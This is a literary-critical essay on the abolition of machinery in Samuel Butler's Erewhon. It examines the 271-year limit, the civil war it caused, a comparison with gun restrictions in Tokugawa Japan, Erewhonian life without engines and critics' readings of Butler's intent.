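In chapter XXIII, the professor argues that nobody can say where consciousness begins, and he goes on to blur the difference between living things and machines. A hen's eggshell holds the egg just as an egg-cup holds the shell, so he calls the shell a machine too. This argument helps him make a steam engine seem half alive, but it makes it harder to explain which machines to destroy. If there is no line between an egg-cup and an engine, there is no obvious reason to stop at three hundred years.

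He could reply that a line may be useful without marking a natural boundary. Countries set a voting age even though judgment develops gradually. A date also spares officials from deciding whether a particular engine is slightly conscious. This is a good but incomplete answer. People can choose a sensible voting age because they know that small children would vote badly and that most adults vote well enough. To set a limit on machines the same way, the Erewhonians would need to know of some machines that were clearly dangerous, and they had none.

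Without such a case, the professor's principle gives no reason to stop before every machine is destroyed. In chapter XXII, the narrator says he believes the anti-machinists would have left no mechanical appliance in the kingdom if the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion had not opposed carrying the new principles "to their legitimate conclusions."

These professors taught at the Colleges of Unreason. According to Chapter XXI, students there had to pass examinations in inconsistency and evasion before they could go on to a degree in hypothetics. The best students learned to defend almost any contradiction and to find a pretext for disregarding almost any instruction. During the war the same professors insisted that the anti-machinists use the latest weapons, so their evasions didn't always lead to moderation.

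The theory behind this came from the Colleges, which held that reason tempts people into drawing "hard and fast lines". They also held that only extremes are logical, but that extremes are always absurd, and that "an illogical mean is better than the sheer absurdity of an extreme." The Erewhonians could have gone to one extreme by keeping every machine, since none had done any harm, or to the other by destroying every machine, since any of them might have dangerous descendants. The professor himself had ruled out the second policy as fatal. The limit of 271 years lies between the two, but no argument leads to that number, and a limit exact to the year is itself a hard and fast line of the kind the Colleges warned against.

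Destroying only some of the machines was less illogical than the Colleges made out. Someone who fears machines but needs some of them to produce food can consistently destroy those he can spare and keep the rest, as the professor proposed. But nobody can defend the particular figure of 271 years by argument.

### Folly or good sense

Butler clearly means the Colleges to be funny. In chapter XXI they argue that reason couldn't exist without unreason, so more unreason must mean more reason. In the preface of June 1872 he says that the most glaring anomalies caused the Erewhonians "no intellectual inconvenience". Yet the narrator, who is rude about most of what he finds in the university, considers the case for teaching unreason much stronger than the case for teaching hypothetics. Unreason also had a good result in this instance, because the people kept their spades.

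Chapters XXVI and XXVII, added in 1901, tell a parallel story about meat. An Erewhonian prophet forbade people to kill animals for food but allowed them eggs and milk. After his death, his disciples reasoned that a fresh egg is a potential chicken and that milk belongs to the calf, so they banned most eggs and all milk. People cheated by claiming that sheep and cattle had killed themselves, usually by running against a butcher's knife, and butchers sold lambs that they claimed to have killed in self-defence.

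Some centuries later a professor of botany argued that plants are as alive as animals, and concluded that people could eat only things like fruit about to rot and yellowed cabbage leaves. Many Erewhonians suspected that he secretly ate meat and wanted to make the prohibition ridiculous. If so, he succeeded, since the country consulted an oracle, which approved of eating, and then repealed the meat laws. The narrator draws the moral that "reason uncorrected by instinct is as bad as instinct uncorrected by reason."

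This suggests that Butler, at least by 1901, thought the Erewhonians were safer when somebody stopped them from being consistent. The Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion may also have protected the abolition itself, since a government that confiscated spades and clothing would have lost its supporters within weeks, just as the botanist's diet ended the meat laws.

But the comparison has limits. The strict meat laws lasted four or five hundred years, about as long as the ban on machines had lasted when the narrator arrived. People broke the meat laws constantly, while the graduates in chapter IX say that breaches of the machine law were almost unheard of. Moderation may explain some of this difference, but so may the anti-machinists' severe treatment of their opponents.

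On balance, the novel treats the number as foolish but the decision to set a limit as sensible. The professors' inconsistency saved the country from starving for lack of a plough, but people still suffered the misery of losing every invention less than 271 years old.

### The same limit in England

If England had adopted the rule in 1872, the year *Erewhon* came out, the cutoff would have been 1601. The professor's minimum of 300 years would have moved it back to 1572, and his preferred 500 years to 1372, as shown in the table. The earlier dates are approximate.

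| Invention | Date | Age in 1872 | 271 years | 300 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | by about 1300 | about 570 | stays | stays | stays |
| Gunpowder weapons | by the 1320s | about 550 | stay | stay | stay |
| Printing press | about 1450 | about 420 | stays | stays | goes |
| Watch | early 1500s | about 360 | stays | stays | goes |
| Stocking frame | 1589 | 283 | stays | goes | goes |
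| Harington's water closet | 1596 | 276 | stays | goes | goes |
| Telescope | 1608 | 264 | goes | goes | goes |
| Newcomen's steam engine | 1712 | 160 | goes | goes | goes |
| Power loom | 1785 | 87 | goes | goes | goes |
| Public steam railway | 1825 | 47 | goes | goes | goes |
| Electric telegraph | 1837 | 35 | goes | goes | goes |

The box mangle would go too, if it really dates from the seventeenth century, which began in 1601. This may be a coincidence.

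In England, raising the limit from 271 years to 300 would make little difference. The English would lose the stocking frame, a knitting machine that the Luddites later smashed in large numbers, and the water closet that Sir John Harington designed. They would lose engines, looms and railways under either limit. Raising it from 300 to 500 would matter far more, because the printing press and the watch would go as well. The professor had given up those 200 years before anyone asked him to. His opponents then spent several years getting the limit down from 300 to 271.

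The rule would be less tidy than the table suggests, because the machines it keeps had changed a great deal since 1601. Printers in 1872 used iron presses, many of them driven by steam. Clockmakers had relied on the pendulum since Christiaan Huygens introduced it in 1656. If England destroyed improvements as well as inventions, its printers would need wooden presses and its clockmakers would have to do without pendulums. Hardly any living workman would have built such a press or clock, so the country might well fall further back than 1601.

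### Why Erewhon looks older than its limit

Erewhon is less advanced than the England of 1601, which it should resemble judging by the English dates. England then had clocks, watches and guns. The narrator compares the Erewhonians with Europeans of the twelfth or thirteenth century, which puts the country roughly 570 to 770 years behind his own time, further back than even the professor wanted to go. Watches are forbidden in Erewhon, and clocks are among the relics in the museum in chapter VII. In chapter IX people shoot birds with crossbows and arrows, "gunpowder being unknown, or at any rate not in use."

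The narrator made his rough estimate after about a day in the country. Shortly afterwards his teacher came in with a printed book, and the university turns out to have its own magazine, so Erewhon must be a few centuries more advanced than he first thought. But this doesn't explain the watches or the gunpowder.

One possible explanation is that the Erewhonians invented things faster than Europeans did. The graduates in chapter IX say that mechanical knowledge was advancing "with prodigious rapidity" before the abolition. If Erewhon had gone from crossbows to railways in 271 years, the limit would have returned it to crossbows.

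The Erewhonians may also have invented things in a different order from Europeans. In chapter XXVII the narrator sees a powerful microscope in the chief museum. The authorities date it to about the time of the botanist. If the prophet lived 2,500 years before the narrator's visit, the botanist lived some 1,800 or 1,900 years before it. European dates are clearly no guide to a country that had microscopes in the age of the Roman Empire. The microscope was well over a thousand years old at the time of the abolition, so the limit would have allowed the Erewhonians to go on making others like it. The narrator mentions none in use, but he may not have come across one, and Butler wrote this chapter about thirty years after he settled on 271.

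The writer who replied to the treatise says in chapter XXV that savages think it an honour to own a gun. The Erewhonians therefore knew about guns when they chose the limit, unless the narrator added an English example of his own, as he admits to doing elsewhere.

The anti-machinists may also have gone beyond the limit. Chapter XXII describes how the victors wrecked "all the more complicated machines" and burned the workshops and every treatise on mechanics, but it doesn't mention the machines' age. The wrecked machines could have included clocks, which are complicated even when the design is old. Nobody can keep making clocks or guns without workshops and people who know how to cut metal accurately, so the victors could have ended the manufacture of machines that were legal.

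Butler says none of this, and the mismatch most likely arose because he thought of a comic number for one chapter and a medieval country for another and never compared them. But within the story, the burning of the workshops explains the missing clocks and guns better than the limit does. If that is what happened, the destruction covered the further two hundred years of inventions that the professor had wanted to include, and the long argument over the mangle made little difference to what survived.

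## The civil war and its cost

All parties in Erewhon agreed on the limit of 271 years, but war still followed. Butler's fullest account of it, in chapter XXII, is only a few sentences long. The abolition plunged the country into "the deepest misery", and a reaction against it very nearly succeeded. Civil war raged for many years and reportedly halved the population. The anti-machinists won, and they treated the machinists so harshly that they "extirpated every trace of opposition". In chapter XXV the narrator refers to civil wars, in the plural, and adds only that they nearly ruined the country.

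Butler doesn't say who the machinists were. He never counts the colliers, engine drivers and coal merchants in the professor's treatise among them, though these people stood to lose their livelihoods. He names no general, battle or besieged town. He also doesn't say which party held the railways, who went hungry, or whether the victors' severity meant execution, prison or exile.

Even the narrator's claim that the victors wiped out the opposition is hard to accept as stated. By his dates, people stayed passionate about machines for two or three hundred years after the revolution, so either all of this passion was on the winning side or some machinists survived.

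### What the professor expected and what happened

The professor had warned his readers that giving up machines would be terrible, so his forecast can be set beside the narrator's report.

| | The professor's forecast (XXIV, XXV) | The narrator's report (XXII, XXV) |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering | "Infinite suffering" | "The deepest misery" |
| Food | As if the population had doubled with nothing more to eat | Nothing |
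| Public order | A "general break-up" and anarchy | A long war between two named parties |
| Support for the abolition | So general that the country will resolve on it | A reaction that nearly succeeded |
| Deaths | No figure | Half the population, killed by the war, according to hearsay |

The professor correctly predicted that abolishing machinery would cause misery, but he overestimated support for abolition. He expected nearly everyone to share his horror of being surpassed, so he didn't allow for resistance. He was willing to accept the suffering caused by living without machines, but he left out the suffering that would come from defeating the people who wanted to keep them. He had noticed that many of his countrymen didn't mind a future under the machines, and he might have considered whether they would resist.

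The professor's forecast about food is harder to check. If a population doubles and its food supply stays the same, there is enough food for only half the people. On a crude reading, then, he predicted that half the Erewhonians would starve, which is the share of its people the country is supposed to have lost. But the narrator blames the whole loss on the war and never mentions a famine.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that Erewhon had ten million people before the abolition and could feed five million without steam. If five million had starved and the war had then killed half the survivors, two and a half million would have been left. The narrator reports that only half the population died, so hunger and war can't each have halved it. Perhaps the fighting killed so many people so early that the rest had enough to eat. Or perhaps most of the dead starved, and later generations blamed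 the war for their deaths.

The second explanation seems more likely, because most deaths in long wars usually come from hunger and disease. In the German lands during the Thirty Years' War, these killed far more people than soldiers did. But this is a guess about what would have happened in a country like Erewhon. Butler doesn't connect the two halves, which are three chapters apart, and he may just have picked a round number twice.

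The cause of death matters to anyone who wants to copy the policy. If weapons killed the Erewhonians, a country whose people all agreed to give up their machines could avoid most of the deaths. If hunger killed them, agreement would not have helped much, because they would have needed just as much food.

A slower withdrawal might have helped. The professor warns about withdrawing steam "suddenly". A population that shrinks by 1% a year halves in about seventy years, and it can do so largely by having fewer children. The professor never considers this, and says people should act quickly because the machines get stronger all the time. He also had a political reason for haste, though he doesn't mention it. A seventy-year withdrawal would have given the machinists that long to change the country's mind, and they nearly won as it was.

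### A benefit that nobody can observe

The Erewhonians could roughly count their dead, but they could not know how many people they had saved. When the narrator arrives four or five hundred years later, no machine has supplanted anybody. This is not evidence for either side, because both the professor's supporters and his opponents would have expected it. His supporters could credit the abolition of machinery, while on his opponents' timescale at most 5% of the time before machines became a threat had passed.

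A rough calculation shows how much the abolition had to reduce the risk of machine rule to justify the war. It rests on three assumptions: living under the machines is as bad for a generation as the death of everyone in it (a harsher view than many Erewhonians took), people count equally whenever they live, and every generation is as large as the one that fought the war. The war's harm then equals the loss of half a generation. If the machines would have ruled over only one generation, the abolition was worth this loss only if it made their rule at least 50 percentage points less likely. If they would have ruled over a hundred generations, half a percentage point would be enough.

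Half a percentage point seems a small reduction to require, but no Erewhonian could have told, then or later, whether the abolition had achieved it or had left the chance unchanged. The people who killed the machinists could therefore never show that the deaths had gained anything.

### How the enemies of machines won

According to chapter XXII, the anti-machinists fought with every known improvement in the art of war, as the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion insisted they should. Inventors produced several new weapons, "offensive and defensive", during the war. As the newest machines in the country, these would have been the most clearly illegal under the 271-year limit.

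Butler is joking, but the advice was sound. If the anti-machinists had refused modern weapons, they would probably have lost to opponents who used them, and the machines would have stayed. Few people call police officers hypocrites for carrying guns to enforce laws against carrying guns. The delay was also trivial on the professor's timescale.

The new weapons are more awkward for his theory that machines improve because people do their struggling for them. A civil war in which people keep inventing better weapons is the clearest example of that struggle. If he was right, the war to stop machines from improving made some of them improve faster.

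Any group that has to fight to make others give up a technology will meet the same difficulty. It can't safely give up the technology itself until its last armed opponent has done so, so its opponents have to trust its promises while it is still building weapons. They have little reason to surrender if they expect to be treated as the machinists were. When the war is over, the winners hold the best weapons in the country, and nobody else is strong enough to make them keep their word.

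The anti-machinists apparently gave up their wartime weapons after winning the civil war. The men who find the narrator in chapter VI carry bows, arrows and pikes, and in chapter IX gunpowder is either unknown or unused. Butler doesn't say when the wartime weapons disappeared. The victors may have destroyed them at once or kept them for a generation or two in case the machinists came back. Giving them up is probably the most surprising thing the anti-machinists did, but the narrator doesn't remark on it.

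### Behind the mountains

The victors could safely disarm because no foreign army threatened them. When the narrator escapes by balloon in chapter XXVIII, he estimates that the mountain ranges are about 150 miles across. The graduates in chapter IX tell him that nobody from the tribes on the other side has entered the country for ages. Conquest may also have helped, since according to chapter XXVI the Erewhonians of 2,500 years ago lived partly by plundering the few nations they had not yet completely conquered.

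The professor seems to take this isolation for granted. He knows that anyone who neglects machinery falls behind competitors, but he applies the point only to individuals. In the pages the narrator translated, the professor never asks what would happen if a neighbouring country kept its machines.

A neighbour that kept its machines could have ruined the abolition by invading Erewhon, which had thrown away its guns. Even if the neighbour stayed at peace, its machines would have gone on improving, and if the professor's forecast was right, they would eventually have supplanted the Erewhonians along with everyone else. A single country can remove this danger only if no other country has the machines or ever invents them.

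Erewhon may for a while have been the only country with steam engines. By the dates in the novel, its people scrapped theirs in about 1370 or 1470. Thomas Newcomen built his in England in 1712 without having heard of them. On the most generous reading, the Erewhonians kept the world without steam engines for between 240 and 340 years, and the civil war over machinery halved their population.

The victory over the machinists left the Erewhonians with only distance to protect them from outsiders who still had machines. In chapter XXIX the narrator proposes to form a company in London, raise at least £50,000, charter a steamer, and send a light gunboat up a river that he thinks will take it to the edge of Erewhon. Smaller boats would carry six-pounder guns. He hopes to persuade seven or eight hundred people at a time to come away, and to take prisoners if the Erewhonians attack. He may be too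 optimistic, but the Erewhonians have no gunpowder to defend themselves with.

Isolation also kept the Erewhonians from learning whether they were right, because the only evidence would have come from watching a country that kept its machines. Living near such a country would have exposed them either to machines that had taken over, as the professor had predicted, or to people with much better weapons.

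### Japan and the gun

Japan is the best-known real case of a country that is supposed to have given up an advanced weapon while its borders were closed. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, dates the arrival of matchlock muskets to 1543, when Portuguese traders sheltered from a storm at the island of Tanegashima. The lord of the island bought two and ordered a swordmaker to copy them. By the time Japan invaded Korea in 1592, about 30% of its soldiers belonged to firearm units. The Tokugawa family won the civil wars of the period and governed Japan as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 to 1868. Like the anti-machinists, they restricted advanced weapons after using them to win a war.

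*Giving Up the Gun* (Perrin 1995, first published in 1979) argued that the Japanese mastered guns and then abandoned them. In the summary given by *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018), Perrin claimed that they stopped using guns for over two hundred years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. Perrin was a professor of English, and people on both sides of the American gun control debate have repeated his account. Enomoto suspects that it appealed to readers in the 1970s who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons.

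Japanese historians have rejected the book for lack of evidence, and the surviving records are hard to reconcile with it. Enomoto reports that peasants in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, a territory governed by a lord under the shogun, had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, although the Japanese are supposed to have stopped using guns between those dates. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had only 200. In the villages on Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the total had grown to 586 by 1836.

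Peasants kept guns because boar and deer ate their crops. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, argues that for much of the period people thought of guns as farm implements for frightening or killing animals. The domain nominally owned the guns, but the village decided who could use them. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year. The village judged him selfish and gave it to somebody it trusted more.

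The warriors kept their guns too, though they had few chances to fire them in battle. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, describes how the guns' roles depended on who owned them. Lords displayed them in processions, and schools of marksmanship wrote dozens of scrolls on how to shoot with the dignity expected of a swordsman. From 1620, the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a ritual salvo.

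The Tokugawa shogunate tightly restricted gun making. In 1607 it made Nagahama the only authorised centre for firearms and gunpowder, and it forbade the gunsmiths there to sell guns without first reporting to the capital, Edo. Later it paid them a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that they would not look for unauthorised customers. The anti-machinists in Erewhon, by contrast, burned the engineers' workshops. In Japan, recorded production fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year or fewer by around 1700. Even so, historians estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 guns, most of them old, were in circulation during the Tokugawa period.

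Designs changed very little. The Japanese knew of the flintlock, which needs no burning cord, from 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721. The flintlock remained a diplomatic present and an object of study.

For about two centuries, Japan's shoguns stopped most progress in firearms without destroying the existing guns, even though thousands of villagers had guns at home. This policy was much closer to the Erewhonian ban on invention than to the destruction of machines. It is also evidence against the professor's view that existing machines had to be destroyed to stop further progress.

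The shoguns deserve a little less credit than this comparison implies, because they had an easy technology to hold back. Once the civil wars were over, hardly anyone needed a better musket, and the old ones were good enough for hunting boar. A manufacturer can profit from a better steam engine in peace as well as war, so a ban on improving engines would probably have needed far more policing.

Peace also depended on restraint by the people who had guns. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used bows, spears or firearms in a dispute over land or water. Enomoto describes an informal agreement between lords and peasants not to shoot at each other. Peasants who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals.

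The agreement broke down in the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38. An estimated 14,000 peasants, many of them good shots from hunting, held out against a much larger government army with cannon. The army killed most of the rebels and their families, perhaps 37,000 people. The local lord then confiscated 324 firearms from the rebels remaining in his domain. The shogunate removed him for failing to prevent the uprising, and in 1639 his successor gave the guns back. The shogun's side had been as merciless as the anti-machinists, but it didn't think peace required getting rid of the guns.

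The shoguns could not keep the rest of the world away for ever. They expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and soon confined the Dutch to an islet at Nagasaki. No foreign war tested Japanese weapons until the nineteenth century. In 1842 the scholar Sakuma Shōzan reported unfavourably on the coastal defences of Edo, and in 1853 an American squadron that included two steam warships arrived to demand a treaty. By then the shogunate was too weak to pay for its own rearmament. It had to let the domains arm themselves, and some of them helped to overthrow it in 1868. Villagers had meanwhile begun to see guns as weapons again. Howell dates this change from the 1840s and links it to fear of masterless samurai and other disorderly people.

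The foreigners' arrival was enough to end Japan's restrictions without a conquest, because it made the restrictions too dangerous to keep. Erewhon would be in a worse position if the narrator's gunboat came, since Japan had working guns and gunsmiths to start from. There is no sign that Butler had Japan in mind, although he published the novel four years after the last shogun fell. In chapter VI his narrator says that Erewhon is not at all like Japan, where everything seems strange.

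A foreign army later imposed the strict gun control for which Japan is now famous. After the Second World War the Allied occupation ordered the Japanese government to collect weapons from civilians as well as soldiers. The government objected, mainly to protect the swords, but failed. Enomoto reports that by the end of March 1946 the police had confiscated 395,891 rifles, 384,212 hunting rifles and 897,786 Japanese swords. Rumours, some spread by the police, that the troops had special detectors frightened people into burying their weapons or handing them in. An ordinance of June 1946 prohibited civilians from owning firearms or swords, with licensed exceptions for hunting guns and valuable artistic swords, and the present law developed from it. The occupiers could disarm the Japanese because they were still armed themselves, and the United States, which led them, was then the only country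 with an atomic bomb.

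## Life without machines and whether the novel approves

When the narrator arrives, the Erewhonians have lived without modern machinery for four or five centuries, and most of what he sees is pleasant. In chapter VII he walks through mountain villages with narrow but fairly clean streets and small shops. The people are so handsome that he forgets about converting them. Even the poorest look tidy, the children are "infinite in number", and farmers have planted every ledge of the valley with chestnuts, walnuts and apple trees. In chapter IX he finds good food and clean inns all the way to the capital, which has great towers and buildings like palaces. The ruined railway station adds to the view at the house of his host, Mr Nosnibor, who has ten or twelve acres of terraced gardens.

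The journey to the capital takes about a month. The driver uses one horse a day and covers thirty to thirty-five miles in six hours, so the whole trip is roughly a thousand miles. A train at thirty miles an hour would need about a day and a half. English mail coaches of the 1830s managed around ten miles an hour by changing horses often, and would have taken a little over four days and nights. The loss of the railways therefore explains only a small part of the month, and the Erewhonians travel slowly even for people with horses. The driver also avoids crowds, which sometimes takes him out of his way. He crosses several large rivers by ferry. A country with railways must once have had strong bridges, but the narrator doesn't say what became of them.

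Other parts of Erewhonian life are far from medieval. Mr Nosnibor made his fortune on a stock exchange (X). In chapter XI a widower has collected on his wife's life insurance after paying only two premiums, and the leading newspaper prints a judge's speech the day after he gives it. None of this needs steam power, and merchants in Amsterdam were already trading company shares in the early seventeenth century.

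The universities are worse, because they discourage original thought. In chapter XXII the Professor of Worldly Wisdom is reputed to have suppressed more originality than perhaps any other living man. When the narrator suggests that progress requires some self-seeking, another professor agrees and says "therefore we object to progress." A younger one explains privately that they do like progress, provided that anyone who learns something new finds out whether his neighbours will agree before he mentions it. Most of the scholars are so afraid of committing themselves that their opinions waste away. A ban on invention would suit them, but the narrator doesn't say whether the ban produced these attitudes or they already existed.

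### What the abolition explains

Butler attributes very little of life in Erewhon to the abolition of machinery. The abolition explains the broken engines, the missing watches and the railway line that is now a road, but nobody tells the narrator that it made the people healthier or the fields better kept.

Some things that look like results of the abolition may have nothing to do with it. In chapter VI, before he has seen the museum, the narrator guesses that the Erewhonians' appliances are five or six hundred years behind Europe's, but adds that the same is true of many Italian villages, and Italy had no law against invention. The Nosnibors' drawing-room has bronze gongs where an English one would have a piano, but the Erewhonians also don't know the diatonic scale, the ordinary scale of European music, and destroying machines would not have removed that.

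The careful farming looks lovely to a visitor, but it may be a burden to the people who do it. In chapter VI the narrator thinks the country is full to overflowing, so the population has apparently recovered from the war, and farmers have to feed it without steam power. People who plant every ledge by hand are usually short of land.

In Butler's novel the Erewhonians put sick people in prison, which explains their good health more obviously than the abolition of machinery does. Their health would be the best argument for life without machines if the abolition had caused it. An English reader of 1872 could easily suppose that it had, since factory towns were smoky and many of their inhabitants sickly, and people who dig and walk instead of minding engines might well be stronger.

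The first unhealthy-looking people the narrator meets are two prisoners waiting to see the magistrate in chapter VII. In chapter VIII he learns that both received long sentences with hard labour, and that the coughing and groaning he hears over his garden wall comes from the prison yard. By chapter X he knows that a jury tries anyone who falls ill before the age of seventy. In chapter XI a man of twenty-three who has already been imprisoned fourteen times for various illnesses gets hard labour for life for having consumption. Until recently the penalty was death. The judge also wants to stop him from having children, and tells him that the unborn "must not be allowed to come near you." Until a reform a few years before the narrator's visit, most sick prisoners died fairly quickly from their labour (XII).

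A country that imprisons the sick for centuries will have fewer sick people on its streets. Fewer may also be born, to the extent that weak health runs in families. Those who are still free have every reason to look well, and they hide their illnesses "by every cunning and hypocrisy and artifice" (X). One lady explains her husband's absence by saying that he has stolen a pair of socks, which is the polite way to say that he is slightly unwell. In chapter XXI the narrator is miserable and losing weight, so he pretends to have taken to drink, and he admits that he is worse than the Erewhonians at concealing pain.

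The malcontents, a minority who want gentler laws, claim in chapter XII that the way the country treats illness causes most of the illness in it. If they are right, illness is common in Erewhon, and some of the people who seemed healthy to the narrator were hiding illness out of fear. He also has a motive to exaggerate when he calls the Erewhonians "a very hardy race, and capable of great endurance", because he hopes to supply them as labourers to Queensland sugar planters. Still, nobody can fake a good physique, so some of the health must be real.

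The dates also make the abolition an unlikely cause of the laws against illness. The ban treats inventors as typhus patients because the Erewhonians regard typhus as one of the worst crimes. Unless somebody added that rule later, the laws against illness must be at least as old as the ban. According to chapter XXVI, the Erewhonians of 2,500 years ago still thought about disease much as other nations do. The laws therefore began between then and the ban, perhaps long before there were any engines to destroy. The cult of good looks may be older still, since the Erewhonians put up the statues on the mountain pass in "a very remote period" to appease the gods of deformity and disease (IX).

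One passage does connect machines with physique. In chapter XXV, the writer who defended machines fears that they will make competition less severe, so that people of inferior physique escape notice and pass their weakness on to their children. He fears that the whole body might eventually become "purely rudimentary". If he was right, destroying the machines would have kept competition fierce and the Erewhonians strong.

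Gillott reads the novel roughly in this way and thinks Butler shared the eugenic vision. He cites Herbert Spencer's *Social Statics* (1851), in which Spencer sees a hidden kindness in the early deaths of the weak, and a notebook entry in which Butler presents the "swell" as an ideal of breeding, health and looks. He also notes that Butler changed "degeneracy of the human body" to "degeneracy of the human race" for the second edition.

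Gillott's argument deserves some weight, because the handsome people of chapter VII are what the writer's theory predicts. But Butler never makes the connection, and the laws against illness would have much the same effect with or without machines. Gillott also claims in support that the Erewhonians once sacrificed their own ugly people, but in chapter IX this is only a rumour, and the narrator's informant denies it.

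### Wealth in horse-power

The Erewhonians destroyed their engines but kept horse-power, a unit for measuring them. In chapter IX the narrator's teacher recommends Mr Nosnibor as "a man of at least 500,000 horse-power", meaning that he can afford to pay for that much lifting. James Watt popularised horse-power to tell customers how many horses a steam engine could replace, so it is an odd unit for a country without steam engines.

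In chapter XXV, Butler attributes the custom of classifying men by their horse-power to the writer who defended the machines. This writer thought of machines as limbs and of a rich man as someone who could command more limbs than his neighbours. Bankers and merchants could send a message across the country in a second and hire a special train, while the poor had only their legs.

The Erewhonians rejected the argument of the writer who defended machines as extra limbs, and they destroyed the trains, but they went on ranking each other by his system, which was based on wealth. The joke suggests how little the abolition changed. Mr Nosnibor can't hire a train, but he has a carriage, and the writer's own example of a really well-developed man was one with "a large box upon wheels, two horses, and a coachman." The courts can still punish people for being poor. The professor who argued against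 machines had complained that they exploited people's preference for material over spiritual interests, and the Erewhonians still have that preference after several centuries without engines.

### Signs that Butler is joking

The narrator never sets out a case against the abolition, but he is rude about it. He jibes at the professor's "unreasoning" (IX) and at the Erewhonians for cutting their own throats (XXVI). He also calls the Erewhonians meek and says that any philosopher with a reputation for learning can get them to sacrifice common sense "at the shrine of logic" (XXVI). The professor's subject, hypothetics, is another hint of disapproval, because the narrator considers it a waste of human energy.

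Chapter XXVI, which Butler added in 1901, describes the Erewhonians as meek and easily led. That doesn't fit the story very well, since meek people would hardly have fought for years over their machines, and a large number of them refused to be led. Butler's complaint in the preface of June 1872 fits even worse. He says the Erewhonians wouldn't listen to arguments about the waste their folly caused unless they saw money dropping out of their pockets or felt immediate pain. People like that would never have given up their railways to avoid a danger ten thousand years away.

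In the same preface, Butler describes the treatise as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", which agrees with what he had told Darwin privately a month earlier. He says he felt sure that readers would miss his intention but preferred not to weaken the chapters by explaining it. But when some readers took his account of the laws against illness as a denial that people are responsible for their actions, he added passages to the chapter on the malcontents to prevent the mistake. Since he knowingly left the machine chapters open to misreading, it isn't surprising that people still disagree about them.

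The narrator is much kinder about another purge, described in Chapter XIII. Some five hundred years before his visit, which is also his later date for the revolution over machines, the capital had so many public statues that people could hardly get about. The citizens rose and "with indiscriminate fury destroyed good and bad alike." Nobody made a statue for about two hundred years. Then sculptors started again without teachers, and in three or four generations they equalled or nearly equalled their predecessors.

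When bad statues began to pile up again, a statesman passed a law under which any public statue comes down after fifty years unless eighteen of twenty-four jurors, picked at random from the street, vote to keep it. The narrator thinks most of the lost statues were bad and the law on the whole satisfactory. Butler could evidently present mass destruction as welcome. He doesn't praise the abolition of machinery in this way, and the Erewhonians never allow machines to return as they allowed sculpture to.

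### Signs that he is serious

Butler gave the professor's argument most of three chapters and the reply about five pages of the 1901 edition. The reply is also weaker than it needed to be. Its author admits that machines may cause the human race to degenerate, and he works out how much particular inventions will contribute to the eventual destruction of the human body. He ends by defending the respect the poor show the rich, which he compares to a dog's veneration for man. The Erewhonians thought the professor won the argument, and most readers would probably agree.

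In chapter XXV, the antiquary examines the narrator's tobacco-pipe and is delighted by a small lump under the bowl. He says it must be what remains of a broad, flat base that once kept a hot pipe from marking the table, much as animals keep traces of organs their ancestors used. Back in England, the narrator looks this up and finds that the antiquary was right. He has made fun of Erewhonian learning for several chapters, yet he confirms the one claim about mechanical evolution that he tests.

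The narrator calls the Erewhonians the best-bred people he has ever met, and by chapter XXII only a lunatic would dream of bringing the forbidden inventions back. Butler could have made the country squalid if he had wanted to show that people can't live well without engines.

None of this shows that Butler approved of the abolition. He told Darwin that he wanted to make an absurd proposition plausible, so he would have written a strong treatise even if he thought its conclusion absurd. The pipe shows that designs carry traces of older designs, but not that machines will rule. The country owes much of its charm to Italy, and Butler could have admired Italian places without wanting to abolish machinery. The narrator finds the people's manners Italian and their looks close to those of robust Italians, and he asks the reader to picture one town as Domodossola or Faido, on the southern side of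 the Alps.

Butler's later views are closer to the reply than to the professor's forecast. In the preface of 1901 he says that the article behind the reply led him to the theory in *Life and Habit*, which he still believed to be sound. He never says anything similar about the forecast. He most likely thought the abolition ridiculous but meant much of what he wrote about how far people depend on machines. The attractive villages need not be evidence for either view, since by his own account *Erewhon* had no central idea.

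### What critics have made of it

Critics have often been more interested in evolution, or in where a person ends and a machine begins, than in the abolition as a policy. Sussman (1968), for example, titled his chapter on Butler in *Victorians and the Machine* "Evolution and the Machine". Neill (2014) says more about the abolition itself in *The Machinate Literary Animal*, and thinks the novel is at least as hostile to reformers who ignore ordinary people's ingrained habits as it is to Victorian prejudice.

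Neill thinks neither the professor nor his opponent speaks for Butler, because each undermines himself. The professor believes that everything people do is as fixed as the fall of a dead leaf, yet his followers set out to change the future. His opponent celebrates machines as human progress, but he worries about degeneracy and hardly minds that only the rich will own the extra limbs. Neill is left with common sense, by which she means people's inherited habits and memories, and every grand project looks absurd beside it.

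The professor could answer Neill's first charge. In chapter XXV he says that a firm belief in a fixed future is one of the forces that make people act, and that it affects the best of them most strongly. Neill attributes this part of the treatise to the defender of machines, which may be why she doesn't count it as an answer. She also says the Erewhonians destroyed all their machines or shut them up in museums, but in the novel they were allowed to keep the older kinds.

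Her appeal to common sense works better for the meat laws, which the Erewhonians eventually repealed, than for the ban on machines, which is still in force when the narrator arrives. By then, living without engines is the inherited habit. If common sense means respecting such habits, anyone who wanted the railways back would now be the absurd reformer.

Neill is more persuasive when she borrows a phrase from E. P. LeMire, who in 1965 described an "endless reversal of meanings" in *Erewhon*. She takes this to mean that Butler exposes the short-sightedness of both the visitor and his hosts. The abolition supports her reading, since the visitor laughs at the Erewhonians for fearing machines while planning to return with a gunboat.

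Neill returned to the narrator's ambitions in *The Made Man and the “Minor” Novel* (2017), which argues that the colonial adventurer owes his success to his entanglement with machines. This narrator's success is mostly still to come, since he admits in chapter I that he has made no money from his discovery, but machines do give him his advantage over the Erewhonians. If Butler meant this, people who give up their machines become prey for people who keep them, which counts against the abolition without making the narrator more admirable.

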